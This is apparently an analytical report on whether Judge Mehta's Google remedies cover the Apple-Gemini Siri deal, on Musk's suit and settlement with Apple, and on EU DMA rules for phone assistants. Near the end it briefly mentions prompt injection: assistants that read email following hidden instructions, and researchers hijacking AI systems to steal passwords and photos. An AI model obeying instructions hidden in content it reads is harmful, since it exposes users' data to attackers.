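Google gives Apple technical help, and technical support counts as Consideration. The government could argue that this help depends on Apple's using Gemini. Google would answer that the help is part of what Apple is buying, which seems right unless Google provides far more than Apple pays for.

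The meaning of "product" is harder to settle. The definition refers to products that use AI "models", which suggests that a model is part of a product rather than a product itself. Apple also owns Siri and decides how it behaves. Under clause IX.CC, Siri AI would itself be a third-party product, so the order would protect it from Google.

Singh discussed a similar distinction in Bloomberg Law two weeks after the announcement. She expected defenders of the deal to compare Gemini to a camera lens, which Apple can buy from any supplier without asking its customers. She thought foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on, were closer to infrastructure because they influence what people learn and which businesses succeed. Her argument is a good reason for a court or legislature to regulate such models, but it does not show that Mehta had already done so.

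The mention of Siri is also weaker evidence than it looks. Google's search engine was already integrated into Siri when Mehta wrote the order, which is enough to explain why he named Siri. The AI part of the clause also has a clear use that doesn't depend on whether it covers hidden models. It would apply if Google paid Apple to offer the Gemini chatbot inside Siri, much as Siri has offered ChatGPT.

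Mehta also rejected the government's proposed catch-all clause against "any exclusive contract" for distributing Google's search, browser and AI products. Google (2025) called the clause unenforceable in a brief, and Mehta agreed that it was too vague, because a company under a court order must have clear notice of what it may not do. A contract could therefore have much the same effect as the illegal search agreements and still fall outside the order.

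Before the announcement, Kershen, a law student at Vanderbilt University, similarly concluded in *Would Exclusive Agreements to Integrate Google’s Gemini into iPhones Conflict with Recent Antitrust Rulings?* that a court would probably not find a violation. The article adds only a little support because Kershen relied on the general leniency of the remedies opinion, not on the clauses above.

On the terms known so far, the one-year limit probably does not apply to the Gemini deal. The government might well persuade a court that AFM 3 Cloud Pro is a product, though the question is close. It would have a much weaker case on the four models that Apple runs on its own chips. Even if the government won on that point, the limit would apply only if Google also required Apple to use its technology or rewarded it for doing so. There is no public evidence of either, though a single undisclosed clause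 could change this conclusion.

Even if the limit applies, the deal may comply with it. The companies announced a multi-year "collaboration", which could be a long-term plan carried out through one-year contracts. At a hearing in October 2025, a lawyer for the government accepted that Google could combine several default agreements in one overall contract if the parties had to renegotiate each agreement every year.

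### Three invented contracts

The following contracts are imaginary, and so are their prices. The results are an analysis of the order's text, not court rulings.

| Contract | One-year limit | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat fee:** Apple pays $1 billion a year for three years to use Gemini models, and may use any others. | Probably does not apply | Probably none |
| **Discount:** Apple pays $1.2 billion a year for three years, but only $900 million in a year when Siri uses no other company's AI. | Applies if a Gemini model is a product | Clause III.G probably bars the discount, even for one year |
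| **Default app:** Google pays Apple $500 million a year for three years to make the Gemini app the iPhone's default chatbot. | Applies | Apple must be free to promote rivals, and Google may not tie the payment to other defaults |

The flat-fee contract is closest to what outsiders know of the real deal. Apple receives no reward for using Gemini more or for using other models less. If Anthropic offered a better model after a year, Apple could switch and lose only the fees it still owed Google. Switching might be expensive, and a critic could fairly object that a long contract with large fixed payments discourages it. But the order limits specific kinds of agreement, and this one looks like an ordinary purchase.

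The discount contract is different because favourable licence terms count as Consideration. Google would be giving Apple $300 million a year for keeping other companies' AI out of Siri. If a Gemini model is a product, the three-year term breaks clause III.K.

Clause III.G is a bigger problem for Google because it depends on what Apple has to give up, not on whether Gemini is a product. ChatGPT is certainly a GenAI Product, so Google could not offer the discount in return for Apple removing ChatGPT from Siri. Google would have a better defence if the discount only required Apple to avoid using rival models to power Siri, because it could then argue that those models, like Gemini, are ingredients rather than products. The clause also covers "developing" rival products, including products Apple owns, so Google is not allowed to pay Apple to stop building its own chatbot.

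The clause should apply to Apple because Apple makes devices. Mehta found that some rules for device makers do not fit Apple, but he meant the ones that stop Google from tying one app to another.

The default-app contract is the simplest case, since the order names the Gemini app and money goes from Google to Apple. Of the three contracts, it also most resembles the search arrangement that Mehta condemned. Its three-year term is illegal, but Google could sign the same contract for one year, pay the same $500 million and offer to renew it each December, as long as it met the other conditions.

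Google could also combine AI and search in one deal, for example by charging Apple only $200 million a year for Gemini models on condition that Google remained the default search engine in Safari. Because the low price would reward Apple for the search default, clause III.M would require the agreement to expire after a year, whether or not a Gemini model counts as a product. This rule limits the danger Olson described, in which Google uses Apple's dependence on its AI to get better terms for search.

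Google might make such a connection without writing it down. Google wanted the order to cover only conditions that appeared in agreements, but Mehta wrote that Google "shall not condition" one thing on another, so that the ban would also cover a refusal to deal. An unwritten condition is still hard to prove, especially between two companies that negotiate with each other every year.

### Timing

The contract rules took effect on 3 February 2026, 60 days after Mehta entered the judgment. Apple and Google had announced their deal three weeks earlier. But Google may not "enter or maintain" an agreement that breaks the one-year limit, so even existing contracts had to comply from 3 February.

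If the one-year limit covers the Gemini deal, the agreement must end within a year of its signing. A three-year contract would therefore have broken the rule as soon as the rule took effect, rather than on the deal's first anniversary.

The judgment lasts for six years, until February 2032, unless the court extends it or the parties agree to end it early. For four years after that, the government can still go to court over violations that occurred while it was in force. The pending appeals could change or cancel the judgment well before it expires.

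### Enforcement

Only the US government and the states that sued Google can ask Mehta to enforce the judgment. States must first consult the federal government and a committee of other states. A competitor that loses business because Google violates the judgment has no right to enforce it.

Competitors can, however, complain to Google's compliance officer, a Google employee whom the government must approve. If Anthropic suspected that the Gemini contract contained an illegal discount, it could write to the officer, and Google would have 30 days to resolve or reject the complaint. The officer would then have to report the outcome to the government.

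Anthropic could instead go to the Technical Committee, five experts who monitor Google at Google's expense. The federal government, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three members choose the other two. The committee can question Google's staff, copy its documents and inspect its source code. It must investigate the complaints it receives and may keep a complainant's name secret. It sends its conclusion and a proposed solution to Google and the government, but it cannot order Google to do anything. If Google refused to change the contract, the government would have to decide whether to return to court.

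Under this system, both the committee and the government can demand a copy of the Gemini contract, which Anthropic cannot see. The government can ask Mehta to explain or change a clause of the judgment without first accusing Google of contempt of court, and Google can also ask for an interpretation. Asking for an interpretation would be the sensible way to settle whether a model is a product, because a judge is unlikely to punish a company for misreading an unclear order.

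Apple has its own reason to be careful, because the order also binds anyone who knows about it and actively joins Google in violating it.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) says a similar committee played an important part in carrying out the remedies against Microsoft two decades ago. But the new committee has to deal with unfamiliar technology and a changing market. Google's right to object to the committee's recommendations on what the order means could slow the committee further. Mehta granted that right because both sides wanted it, though he doubted their assurance that they would bring him only the most important disputes.

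### What happened in 2026

No known public ruling, official statement or complaint addresses whether the judgment covers the Gemini deal. The closest is a sentence in the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment*, filed on 4 May 2026. The government and the states reported that they had used their powers to obtain "a recent agreement between Google and a third party" and were checking whether it complied.

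They did not name the third party. The Gemini deal would be an obvious contract to examine, because it was recent and famous, and the companies had described it as lasting several years. But Google also had to make its contracts with phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies comply with the new rules, so the agreement could easily be one of those, or even Apple's search contract. The sentence does show that the government was reading at least one of Google's new contracts and not relying on the company's word.

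Google's lawyers told the government on 27 February that the company believed it had done everything necessary to comply with the contract rules. If the Gemini deal was in force by then, Google presumably thought the deal either fell outside the rules or complied with them.

The enforcement system was slow to start. Mehta appointed the committee's first three members on 21 January, but they did not begin full work until 30 March, after long contract negotiations. The government rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer and approved Terry Morrison-Wells, Alphabet's head of enterprise risk management, on 26 March. The website for complaints to Google was still not open in early May, three months after the contract rules took effect. A competitor that objected to the Gemini deal that spring could write to the government, but the new channels were barely working.

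The two sides then argued over whether Google should see confidential information that other companies give the committee. A company that depends on Google's app store or cloud service may not want Google to know what it has told the committee. Mehta said he wanted the committee to gather information without being "deterred by disclosure concerns", according to a May filing by the US Department of Justice. In June he decided that Google deserved more information about the committee itself and predicted that future disputes could be resolved "very quickly", as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee 'battle royale'*. Two months later, the parties were still discussing who would cover legal claims against the committee's members and staff, according to another department filing.

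The lack of public complaints or committee statements about the Gemini deal is weak evidence that it complies with the judgment. The committee's members cannot comment publicly on its work, its regular reports go to the government, and complainants can remain anonymous. Someone could have complained about the deal without anyone outside the process knowing.

The deal has come up explicitly in the appeal, as an argument for tougher rules. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) describes a brief that the campaign group filed in August. The group contends that Google "apparently subsidizes" Apple's use of its AI, because Google's search payments to Apple are so much larger than Apple's reported fee for Gemini. If Google had agreed to a low AI price in return for the search default, the one-year expiry rule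 in clause III.M would apply. But the gap between the two payments does not show that the companies made such a bargain, since the search payments were already that large long before the Gemini deal.

The group also objects to the "enormous sums" it says Google pays Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on Galaxy phones. The judgment plainly covers such payments and allows them for a year at a time, but the group asked the appeals court to ban payments for AI defaults altogether. In its announcement of the brief, the group did not accuse Google of violating the judgment through its deal with Apple.

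## Musk's own interest and his lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

When Musk criticised the Gemini deal, his company SpaceXAI was competing with Google and suing Apple and OpenAI. Its chatbot, Grok, competes for users with Gemini and ChatGPT. SpaceXAI had filed the lawsuit less than five months earlier because Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone and had not done the same for Grok.

The Gemini deal weakened SpaceXAI's position, though it probably took away an opportunity more than any existing business. An iPhone owner who gets good answers from Siri has less reason to open Grok, and Apple has less need of another AI company's help. But reports of how Apple chose its model supplier named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the candidates, not SpaceXAI. iPhone owners can still install the Grok app, as they could before the deal. Musk wanted Grok built into the iPhone's own features, as ChatGPT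 was, and the lawsuit is the clearest public evidence of this.

Musk has his own ways to reach AI users. SpaceX owns both SpaceXAI and X Corp, the company behind X, as Constantin (2026) noted in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. SpaceX also runs the Starlink satellite internet network. X offers Grok to its users, and Tesla, the carmaker Musk heads, has added Grok to its cars. This gives Musk a much smaller version of the advantage Google gets from putting Gemini into Android.

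The boundaries between these companies appear loose. In June 2026, Hal Ray, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the lawsuit, ordered a search of Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email accounts. 9to5Mac reported that xAI's finance chief had emailed Musk's SpaceX address about xAI business. Musk's companies objected, but the trial judge, Mark Pittman, upheld the order.

### Musk's changing objections

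Musk had been criticising Apple's choice of AI partners since June 2024.

| Date | What Musk objected to | His reason | What he threatened or sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple's plan to build ChatGPT into its devices | Users' security and privacy | A ban on Apple devices at his companies |
| Early August 2025 | The App Store's treatment of Grok | Apple was favouring ChatGPT | "Immediate legal action" |
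| Late August 2025 | The ChatGPT integration again | It monopolised two markets | A court order and billions of dollars |
| January 2026 | Apple's choice of Gemini models | Too much power for Google | Nothing |

In a 2024 post, Musk called it "patently absurd" that Apple could not make its own AI but thought it could ensure that OpenAI would protect users, as Nolan reported. He did not mention competition in that post. A year later he was angry that Apple had never put Grok on the App Store's list of "Must Have" apps, where ChatGPT often appeared, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025). He called Apple's conduct an "unequivocal antitrust violation". Apple denied any bias, and some of ChatGPT's rivals had topped the store's chart.

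Musk's reasons changed from privacy to rankings to monopoly to Google's size, but each time he objected to a real or perceived advantage that Apple gave a competitor of Grok. Commercial interest explains this pattern well. A sincere belief that Apple should not favor some AI companies over others would also explain most of it, but not the privacy complaint.

### The case against Apple and OpenAI

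X Corp and xAI filed a 61-page complaint in Texas on 25 August 2025, two weeks after Musk's threat, according to PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, alleging they are stifling AI competition*. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and generative AI chatbots. The case went to Judge Pittman in Fort Worth.

Their argument starts with the agreement that Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024. They called it an "exclusive arrangement" that "made ChatGPT the only generative AI chatbot integrated into the iPhone", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026). They said it gave OpenAI sole access to billions of prompts, the questions and instructions that people give a chatbot. OpenAI could use those prompts to train better models, which would attract more users and more prompts, while Grok would have no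 access to them. Judge Mehta had described a similar cycle in the search case.

Apple's supposed reward was protection for the iPhone against "super apps", which combine services such as messaging, payments and shopping. Someone who does almost everything in one super app can change phones easily, because the app works the same way on any of them. Musk has long wanted X to become a super app. If AI makes super apps more capable, Apple has a reason to hold back AI companies that might build one. To gather evidence for this theory, Musk's companies sought documents from at least eight foreign super-app companies, 9to5Mac reported. In January 2026, South Korea rejected their request for documents from Kakao.

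xAI also argued in the complaint that without its "exclusive" ChatGPT deal, Apple would have no reason not to feature the X and Grok apps more prominently in the App Store, according to Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition* (2025). That is a weak inference, since Apple's editors could have left Grok off a list of recommended apps for many reasons, including its quality or the content it produces.

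Musk's companies asked the court to stop the alleged scheme and award them billions of dollars. A private plaintiff that wins a US antitrust case is awarded three times the losses it proves, which helps explain the size of the demand.

### The defence

Apple and OpenAI denied the claims. Apple told the court that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that Apple's plans to partner with other chatbots were widely known, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). OpenAI said that material in Musk's own complaint contradicted the claim of exclusivity.

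Apple went further in November 2025, arguing that Musk's companies had effectively conceded that no exclusive agreement existed, according to MLex's *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims* (2025). Apple said this left only the fact that it had integrated no other chatbot and had turned many down. It said its opponents could "identify no court that has ever accepted this theory of exclusive dealing".

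The search case is of only limited help to Musk's side, because Google's contracts required partners to make Google the only preset search engine. If Apple's contract with OpenAI contains no such promise, Apple was just choosing its suppliers. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals.

Musk's companies would also have to show that the arrangement closed off a substantial part of the market. That looks difficult because ChatGPT already had a huge audience through its own app and website, and iPhone owners had to turn on the Siri link themselves. An Ars Technica headline indicates that OpenAI disputed the arithmetic behind the claim about billions of prompts.

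### The rulings before trial

Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025. His order gives Musk's theory very little support, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Pittman said that his brief order was not a judgment on the merits, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. MLex's *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed* (2025) reported that he thought the issues were better suited to summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge reviews both sides' evidence and decides whether a jury has anything to resolve.

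The two sides then fought over evidence. The case generated more than 135 entries in the court's record in less than five months. On 22 January 2026, ten days after Musk's post about Google, Ray refused to order OpenAI to hand over its source code. Musk's companies wanted to use the code to show that Apple could have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once. Ray found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and said that Musk's companies had not first tried less intrusive ways to get the information.

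In that dispute, OpenAI's defence was in tension with Apple's. OpenAI had argued that technical obstacles made it impossible to put Grok into Apple Intelligence, according to 9to5Mac. Apple was emphasising its freedom to add other chatbots, which would mean little if the technology could support only one. OpenAI offered to drop arguments about technical feasibility that depended on its source code, but Musk's companies did not accept.

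In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of deliberately destroying evidence. The brief relied on a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who had since joined OpenAI and who said that senior xAI staff discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Musk allegedly set his own messages to disappear within a week. xAI's lawyers had said they knew of no relevant messages of this kind. If the accusation is true, some of the best evidence of why Musk sued no longer exists.

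In May, the court gave Musk's companies access to more of Apple's records, letting them search the documents of Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, because he might have unique evidence about the ChatGPT integration. It refused the same request for Tim Cook, 9to5Mac reported.

### How the Gemini deal affects the case

Apple announced the Gemini deal three and a half months after telling the court that it was free to work with other AI companies, and it kept its ChatGPT integration. The deal supports the defence, because Apple could hardly have done both if its contract with OpenAI had barred it from using any other company's AI.

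The support is weaker than it first appears because Google and OpenAI supply different things. Musk's companies complained that ChatGPT was the only chatbot inside the iPhone. Google supplies models that work under Siri's name, and the deal does not let iPhone owners ask Siri to pass a question to the Gemini chatbot. Apple could therefore have bought Google's models even if OpenAI had an exclusive right to be the named chatbot. Apple also signed with Google after Musk had sued, and a court may give less weight to what a defendant does after being sued. However, Apple had said long before the lawsuit that it planned to support more AI providers.

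The deal fits another part of Musk's complaint, that Apple decides which AI companies get into the iPhone. Apple has now chosen twice, and neither company was small. Even if SpaceXAI offered a better model or a lower price, it could not reach Siri's users unless Apple agreed. This describes Apple's power accurately, but as a legal claim it conflicts with the rule that companies may usually choose their suppliers.

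The argument about training data does not apply to Google. Musk's companies said that OpenAI learned from iPhone users' prompts, but Apple has designed Siri AI so that Google cannot read Siri users' prompts. By the reasoning in Musk's lawsuit, the Gemini deal should therefore do less damage to competitors than the ChatGPT agreement did.

The new Siri may also limit what Musk's companies can gain from the case. If Siri answers most general questions itself, fewer prompts will reach OpenAI through the iPhone, and a court order to end the ChatGPT arrangement would change little. Musk's companies could still seek damages for past losses, but those losses would probably stop growing.

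### Are Musk's two complaints consistent?

In August 2025, Musk's companies told a court that Apple was helping OpenAI monopolise chatbots. In January 2026, Musk complained that Apple was giving Google too much power. Both complaints could be right, since Apple might favour one company and then another, but they conflict over what would be good for competition.

If OpenAI has a monopoly in chatbots, Apple's decision to work with OpenAI's strongest competitor should weaken it. Someone who believed the lawsuit's account of the market might therefore have welcomed the Gemini deal, at least as an improvement, while a person mainly afraid of Google might have been glad that Siri sent some questions to OpenAI.

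Musk could reply that a market with two giants is not much better than a market with one if smaller companies still can't get in. That position is coherent and resembles Kshirsagar's worry about a handful of firms controlling AI. But it is broader than Musk's post, which presented the problem as Google's and didn't mention smaller companies or Apple's power to choose among them.

Musk might add that he worried about Google first, backed the founding of OpenAI for that reason, and was still worried about Google when he later turned against OpenAI. That history would help explain why he makes both complaints, but they still conflict over whether a deal that strengthens OpenAI's main competitor is good or bad for the chatbot market.

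A consistent version of Musk's view would be that no phone maker should give one AI company a place on its phones that others cannot get. That principle would apply equally to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and would raise questions about Grok's place in Tesla's cars. Musk has not publicly committed to such a general principle in these disputes, and his decision to settle with Apple makes it harder to believe that he holds one.

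### The settlement with Apple

On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple "with prejudice", meaning the companies cannot bring those claims again. Apple did not object, and Pittman agreed the same day, as Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. The claims against OpenAI continued. The companies gave no reasons in their filing and did not mention a settlement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), but it soon emerged that they had signed a confidential one.

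OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported that OpenAI said the terms might undermine the accusations it still faced. If Apple had promised to integrate Grok, for example, OpenAI could argue that its own contract had never prevented Apple from doing so. No public evidence shows that Apple made such a promise.

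Pittman ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of their settlement to read in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported that by 18 September the court had ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining case. The ruling makes it less likely that the settlement contains anything that would clearly help OpenAI, though a judge can find a document irrelevant for narrower reasons.

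Dropping Apple does not necessarily reduce what Musk's companies can win. In a US antitrust conspiracy case, each defendant can be liable for the whole loss. Suppose a jury found that Musk's companies had lost $1 billion, and Apple had paid $200 million to settle. The court would triple the loss to $3 billion and subtract Apple's payment, so OpenAI would owe $2.8 billion. These figures are invented, and Apple may have paid nothing.

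The settlement limits what the case could do for other AI companies. A court could still order OpenAI not to enforce an exclusive arrangement, but it is very unlikely to make Apple open Siri to competing chatbots now that Apple is no longer a defendant. Musk's companies gave up their claims against the company that controls access to the iPhone and kept those against a direct competitor. If Musk's main concern was access for everyone, that choice is strange. It makes more sense if Apple offered his companies something valuable, or if they had decided they would probably lose to Apple, but the public record does not show which.

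It is also unclear whether the settlement prevents Musk's companies from suing over the Gemini deal. A dismissal with prejudice normally prevents a second lawsuit over the same events, and Apple's agreement with Google is separate from its agreement with OpenAI. But companies often give up other claims when they settle, so Musk's companies may have promised not to challenge the Gemini deal. If they did, Musk may never take that complaint against Apple further than his January post.

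Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of taking trade secrets. Two months later, Apple and SpaceXAI had ended their dispute and were both suing OpenAI. This does not fit well with the idea that Apple and OpenAI were monopolists protecting each other, although companies that worked together in 2024 could easily have fallen out by 2026.

### Motive and truth

OpenAI has argued throughout the case that Musk uses the courts as a business weapon. When it asked the court to dismiss the suit, it accused him of "lawfare" and of trying to give a business grievance "a legal patina", according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025). It later told the court that Musk and his companies had taken part in more than 1,000 cases in five years. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing him this way, but he has lost to it twice in other cases.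 A jury rejected one of his claims in May 2026, as Constantin noted. In June, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's accusation that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

This record is a good reason not to take Musk's word for things, which matters more when a claim has little other support. His accusation that Apple favoured ChatGPT in the App Store rested mostly on his credibility, because he offered little evidence and outsiders could not see how Apple's editors made their choices.

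Musk's interest in selling Grok subscriptions doesn't change the evidence for or against his criticism of the Gemini deal, and anyone can check the facts it relies on. Google owns Android and Chrome, Apple has published a description of the models that Google helped it build, and several firms measure how many people use each chatbot.

Motive can still affect which facts a person mentions. Musk had a reason to leave out Apple's control of Siri and ChatGPT's large lead over Gemini, and he left out both. His argument is therefore worth checking for omissions, as is Google's claim that people use its search engine because they want to.

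Competitors are often useful critics because they know the industry and notice quickly when a route to customers closes, while ordinary users may never learn that an alternative existed. Much of the evidence about data in the search case concerned Microsoft, which had plenty to gain from a ruling against Google. Mehta tested that evidence at trial and did not dismiss it on account of its source. Musk's claims against Apple will not be tested that way, because he settled before the trial.

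US antitrust law separates a competitor's interest from the public's. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the owners of some bowling alleys sued a large company that had bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open, seeking the profits they would have earned if those alleys had closed. The Supreme Court ruled against them because their losses came from continued competition, and antitrust law is meant to prevent the harm caused by reduced competition. SpaceXAI is in a similar position if Apple chose Gemini because it was better or cheaper. It would have a stronger complaint if Google had used its search payments or Android to win the contract, but Musk has not shown that it did.

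Musk's other holdings also expose him to a charge of hypocrisy. He objects to Google combining AI with an operating system and a browser, while his own companies combine AI with a social network, satellites and cars. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Musk of manipulating X "to benefit himself and his own companies", according to Nolan. Altman is also a competitor, so his accusation needs evidence as much as Musk's does.

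Even if the charge is fair, it doesn't make Google less powerful. Google's routes to AI users are also much larger than Musk's. A rule limiting how much AI companies can own of the routes to their users might reasonably treat the two differently because of their size, or it might restrict both. Musk's holdings are a reason to ask whether he would accept such a rule for himself.

Musk's interest counts most against the word "unreasonable", a judgment for which he gave no argument that a reader could check. An unexplained judgment from a neutral expert would be worth something, but Musk owned a competing chatbot and was suing Apple at the time, so his is worth very little.

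## How regulators in Europe, Britain and Japan treat assistants on phones

Regulators in the European Union, Britain and Japan can order Apple to open the iPhone to rival assistants without a lawsuit like the one Musk's companies brought. In each place, an authority can name the few companies that run the most important platforms and set rules for them in advance, without having to prove in court that a company abused a monopoly.

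The main attraction of this approach is speed. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that enforcing ordinary competition law case by case would have cost more and taken much longer. The Commission was assessing its own work, but the US search case against Google, which began in 2020 and is still under appeal, supports its claim about time. The drawback is that lawmakers have to guess which products will matter, and all three laws predate assistants that can operate a phone.

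### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which it designates companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers* (2023), a gatekeeper has a significant effect on the EU market, gives businesses an important route to their customers, and holds a position that is likely to last.

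The law presumes that a very large company is a gatekeeper if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a service below those thresholds after an investigation, as it did with iPadOS, the iPad's operating system. A gatekeeper then has six months to comply. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

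By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies for 23 services. Apple's are iOS, iPadOS, Safari and the App Store. Google's eight include its search engine and the two products Musk named, Android and Chrome.

The most important rule for assistants is Article 6(7), which requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use, free of charge, any operating system feature that its own services can use. The gatekeeper may add security measures only if they are strictly necessary and proportionate.

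### Why Siri is not on the list

Virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service that the Commission can regulate under the DMA. The law defines an assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices, which clearly includes Siri. But as Constantin noted, the Commission had not designated any assistant by September 2026, and it has announced no such designation since.

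The numerical test is probably part of the reason. Siri has plenty of users, but its business users are harder to identify. The DMA counts developers who make an app or function available through the assistant, so it could leave out many companies that depend on an assistant to send them customers.

In a joint letter to Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, European broadcasting associations (2026) asked the Commission to designate major assistants and smart-television systems as gatekeepers. Advanced Television's *European broadcasters urge EC to apply gatekeeper rules to CTVs* (2026) reports that the associations also asked the Commission to interpret "business users" broadly and to investigate under the more flexible route if no assistant met the numerical thresholds.

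Broadcasters care because an assistant may decide which station plays when someone asks for the news in a car or kitchen. They complained of a "regulatory void" that let assistants become gatekeepers in practice, according to PYMNTS. The Star's *Broadcasters urge EU to tighten rules for Big Tech* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed it had received the letter and was assessing it. The article names Siri and Amazon's Alexa as the best-known assistants.

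Five weeks later, in its April review, the Commission concluded that the DMA did not need amending. It promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, but set no date. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, objected that the review contained no concrete measures on AI and wanted the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

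Designation would require Apple to show iPhone owners a list of assistants when they first used Siri and let them pick a default, as it already does with browsers. Mozilla reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after Apple introduced the browser choice screen, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. Firefox started from a small share, though, and the experiment with Bing suggests that a choice screen does little when people already have a strong favourite.

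But makers of rival assistants can ask for access to the iPhone even if the Commission does not designate Siri. Article 6(7) already applies to iOS, so it covers features that iOS gives to Siri.

### The order to open Android

The Commission applied this rule to Google first. On 27 January 2026, two weeks after Apple and Google announced the Gemini deal, it opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services on Android. It issued a binding decision on 16 July.

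The decision covers 11 Android features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes in detail. Some are ways to start an assistant, such as holding down the home button or saying "Hey Google". Others let an assistant see the screen, search data that apps store on the phone, or operate an app in the background. For example, a person could ask a rival assistant to read a shopping list in one app and order the items in another. Gemini has been almost the only assistant with these abilities on Android.

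Google must open most of the features by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at the same time. The order also applies to Android phones from other manufacturers. If Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, it must make that function available to competitors at the same time as Gemini.

An assistant with this much access could do serious damage, so Google may restrict five of the features to companies that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent certifiers will check applicants, and each decision may take no more than four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the publisher's legal blog, criticises this scheme for giving Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. The five features include nearly everything an assistant needs to act inside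 other apps. Google may not add commercial conditions, but it could still delay access for months by arguing about what is safe.

In a second decision that day, the Commission told Google to share anonymised search data with competitors from January 2027. Chatbots that offer search are eligible to receive the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Neither decision carries a fine, because the Commission uses this kind of proceeding to explain how to comply, not to rule on whether Google has broken the law. Google can challenge both decisions in court.

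### Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI

Apple is under no comparable order for assistants on the iPhone. The two detailed decisions it received in March 2025 concern other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, and how Apple handles developers' requests for access. The public argument over assistants began on 8 June 2026, when Apple introduced Siri AI and said EU customers would not get it on iPhones or iPads.

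Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) said that regulators wanted the company to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", which would let a rival assistant read messages, make purchases and open files without the owner's continuing control. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

Apple responded with a plan for a "Trusted System Agent", software that would give a rival assistant only the owner's data it needed. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce this software over 18 months. Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri* reports that Apple had proposed it in November 2025 but had not built it, because it wanted approval first.

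The Commission replied that the DMA allowed Apple to release Siri AI if competitors got equivalent access with the user's consent. It said Apple had not offered a concrete proposal that complied with the law and had instead asked for an exemption of 18 months or more. In the Commission's view, the exemption would have been illegal and might have entrenched Apple while the market for AI assistants was still forming.

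Apple's security concern is real. An assistant that reads email can follow instructions hidden in a message, and the more apps it controls, the more harm it can do. But Siri AI faces the same danger, so the concern is a better reason to check every assistant carefully than to give Apple's a long head start.

Apple released Siri AI for Macs in the EU. The Mac's operating system is not a designated service, so Apple doesn't have to give competitors equivalent access there. This suggests that Siri AI is missing from European iPhones more because of the duty to share access than because of any danger in Siri AI itself.

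Apple's complaint about consistency is stronger. The Commission refused to give Apple 18 months, yet it gave Google more than 12 months to open most Android features and more than 24 to allow simultaneous wake phrases, and Gemini keeps its advantages in the meantime. One difference is that Gemini's features were already on the market, whereas Apple wanted permission to launch new ones on unequal terms, but that may matter little to a competitor waiting for access.

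Markeviciute (2026) raised a broader objection in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*. A Commission spokesperson had compared the DMA to a speed limit, saying that a police officer would exempt nobody from it. Markeviciute answered that a speed limit is a fixed number, while the Commission decides as it goes along whether a gatekeeper's solution is good enough. That is a fair description of Article 6(7). The Android decision partly fixes this problem by listing features and dates, and Apple could benefit from similar detail.

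The company would prefer a different law. In a submission to the review, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA, or at least to have an independent agency enforce it and to involve data protection and cybersecurity authorities. Apple also said the rules were delaying features such as live translation on its AirPods earphones. The Commission said it had "absolutely no intention" of repealing the law (Fortune, 2025).

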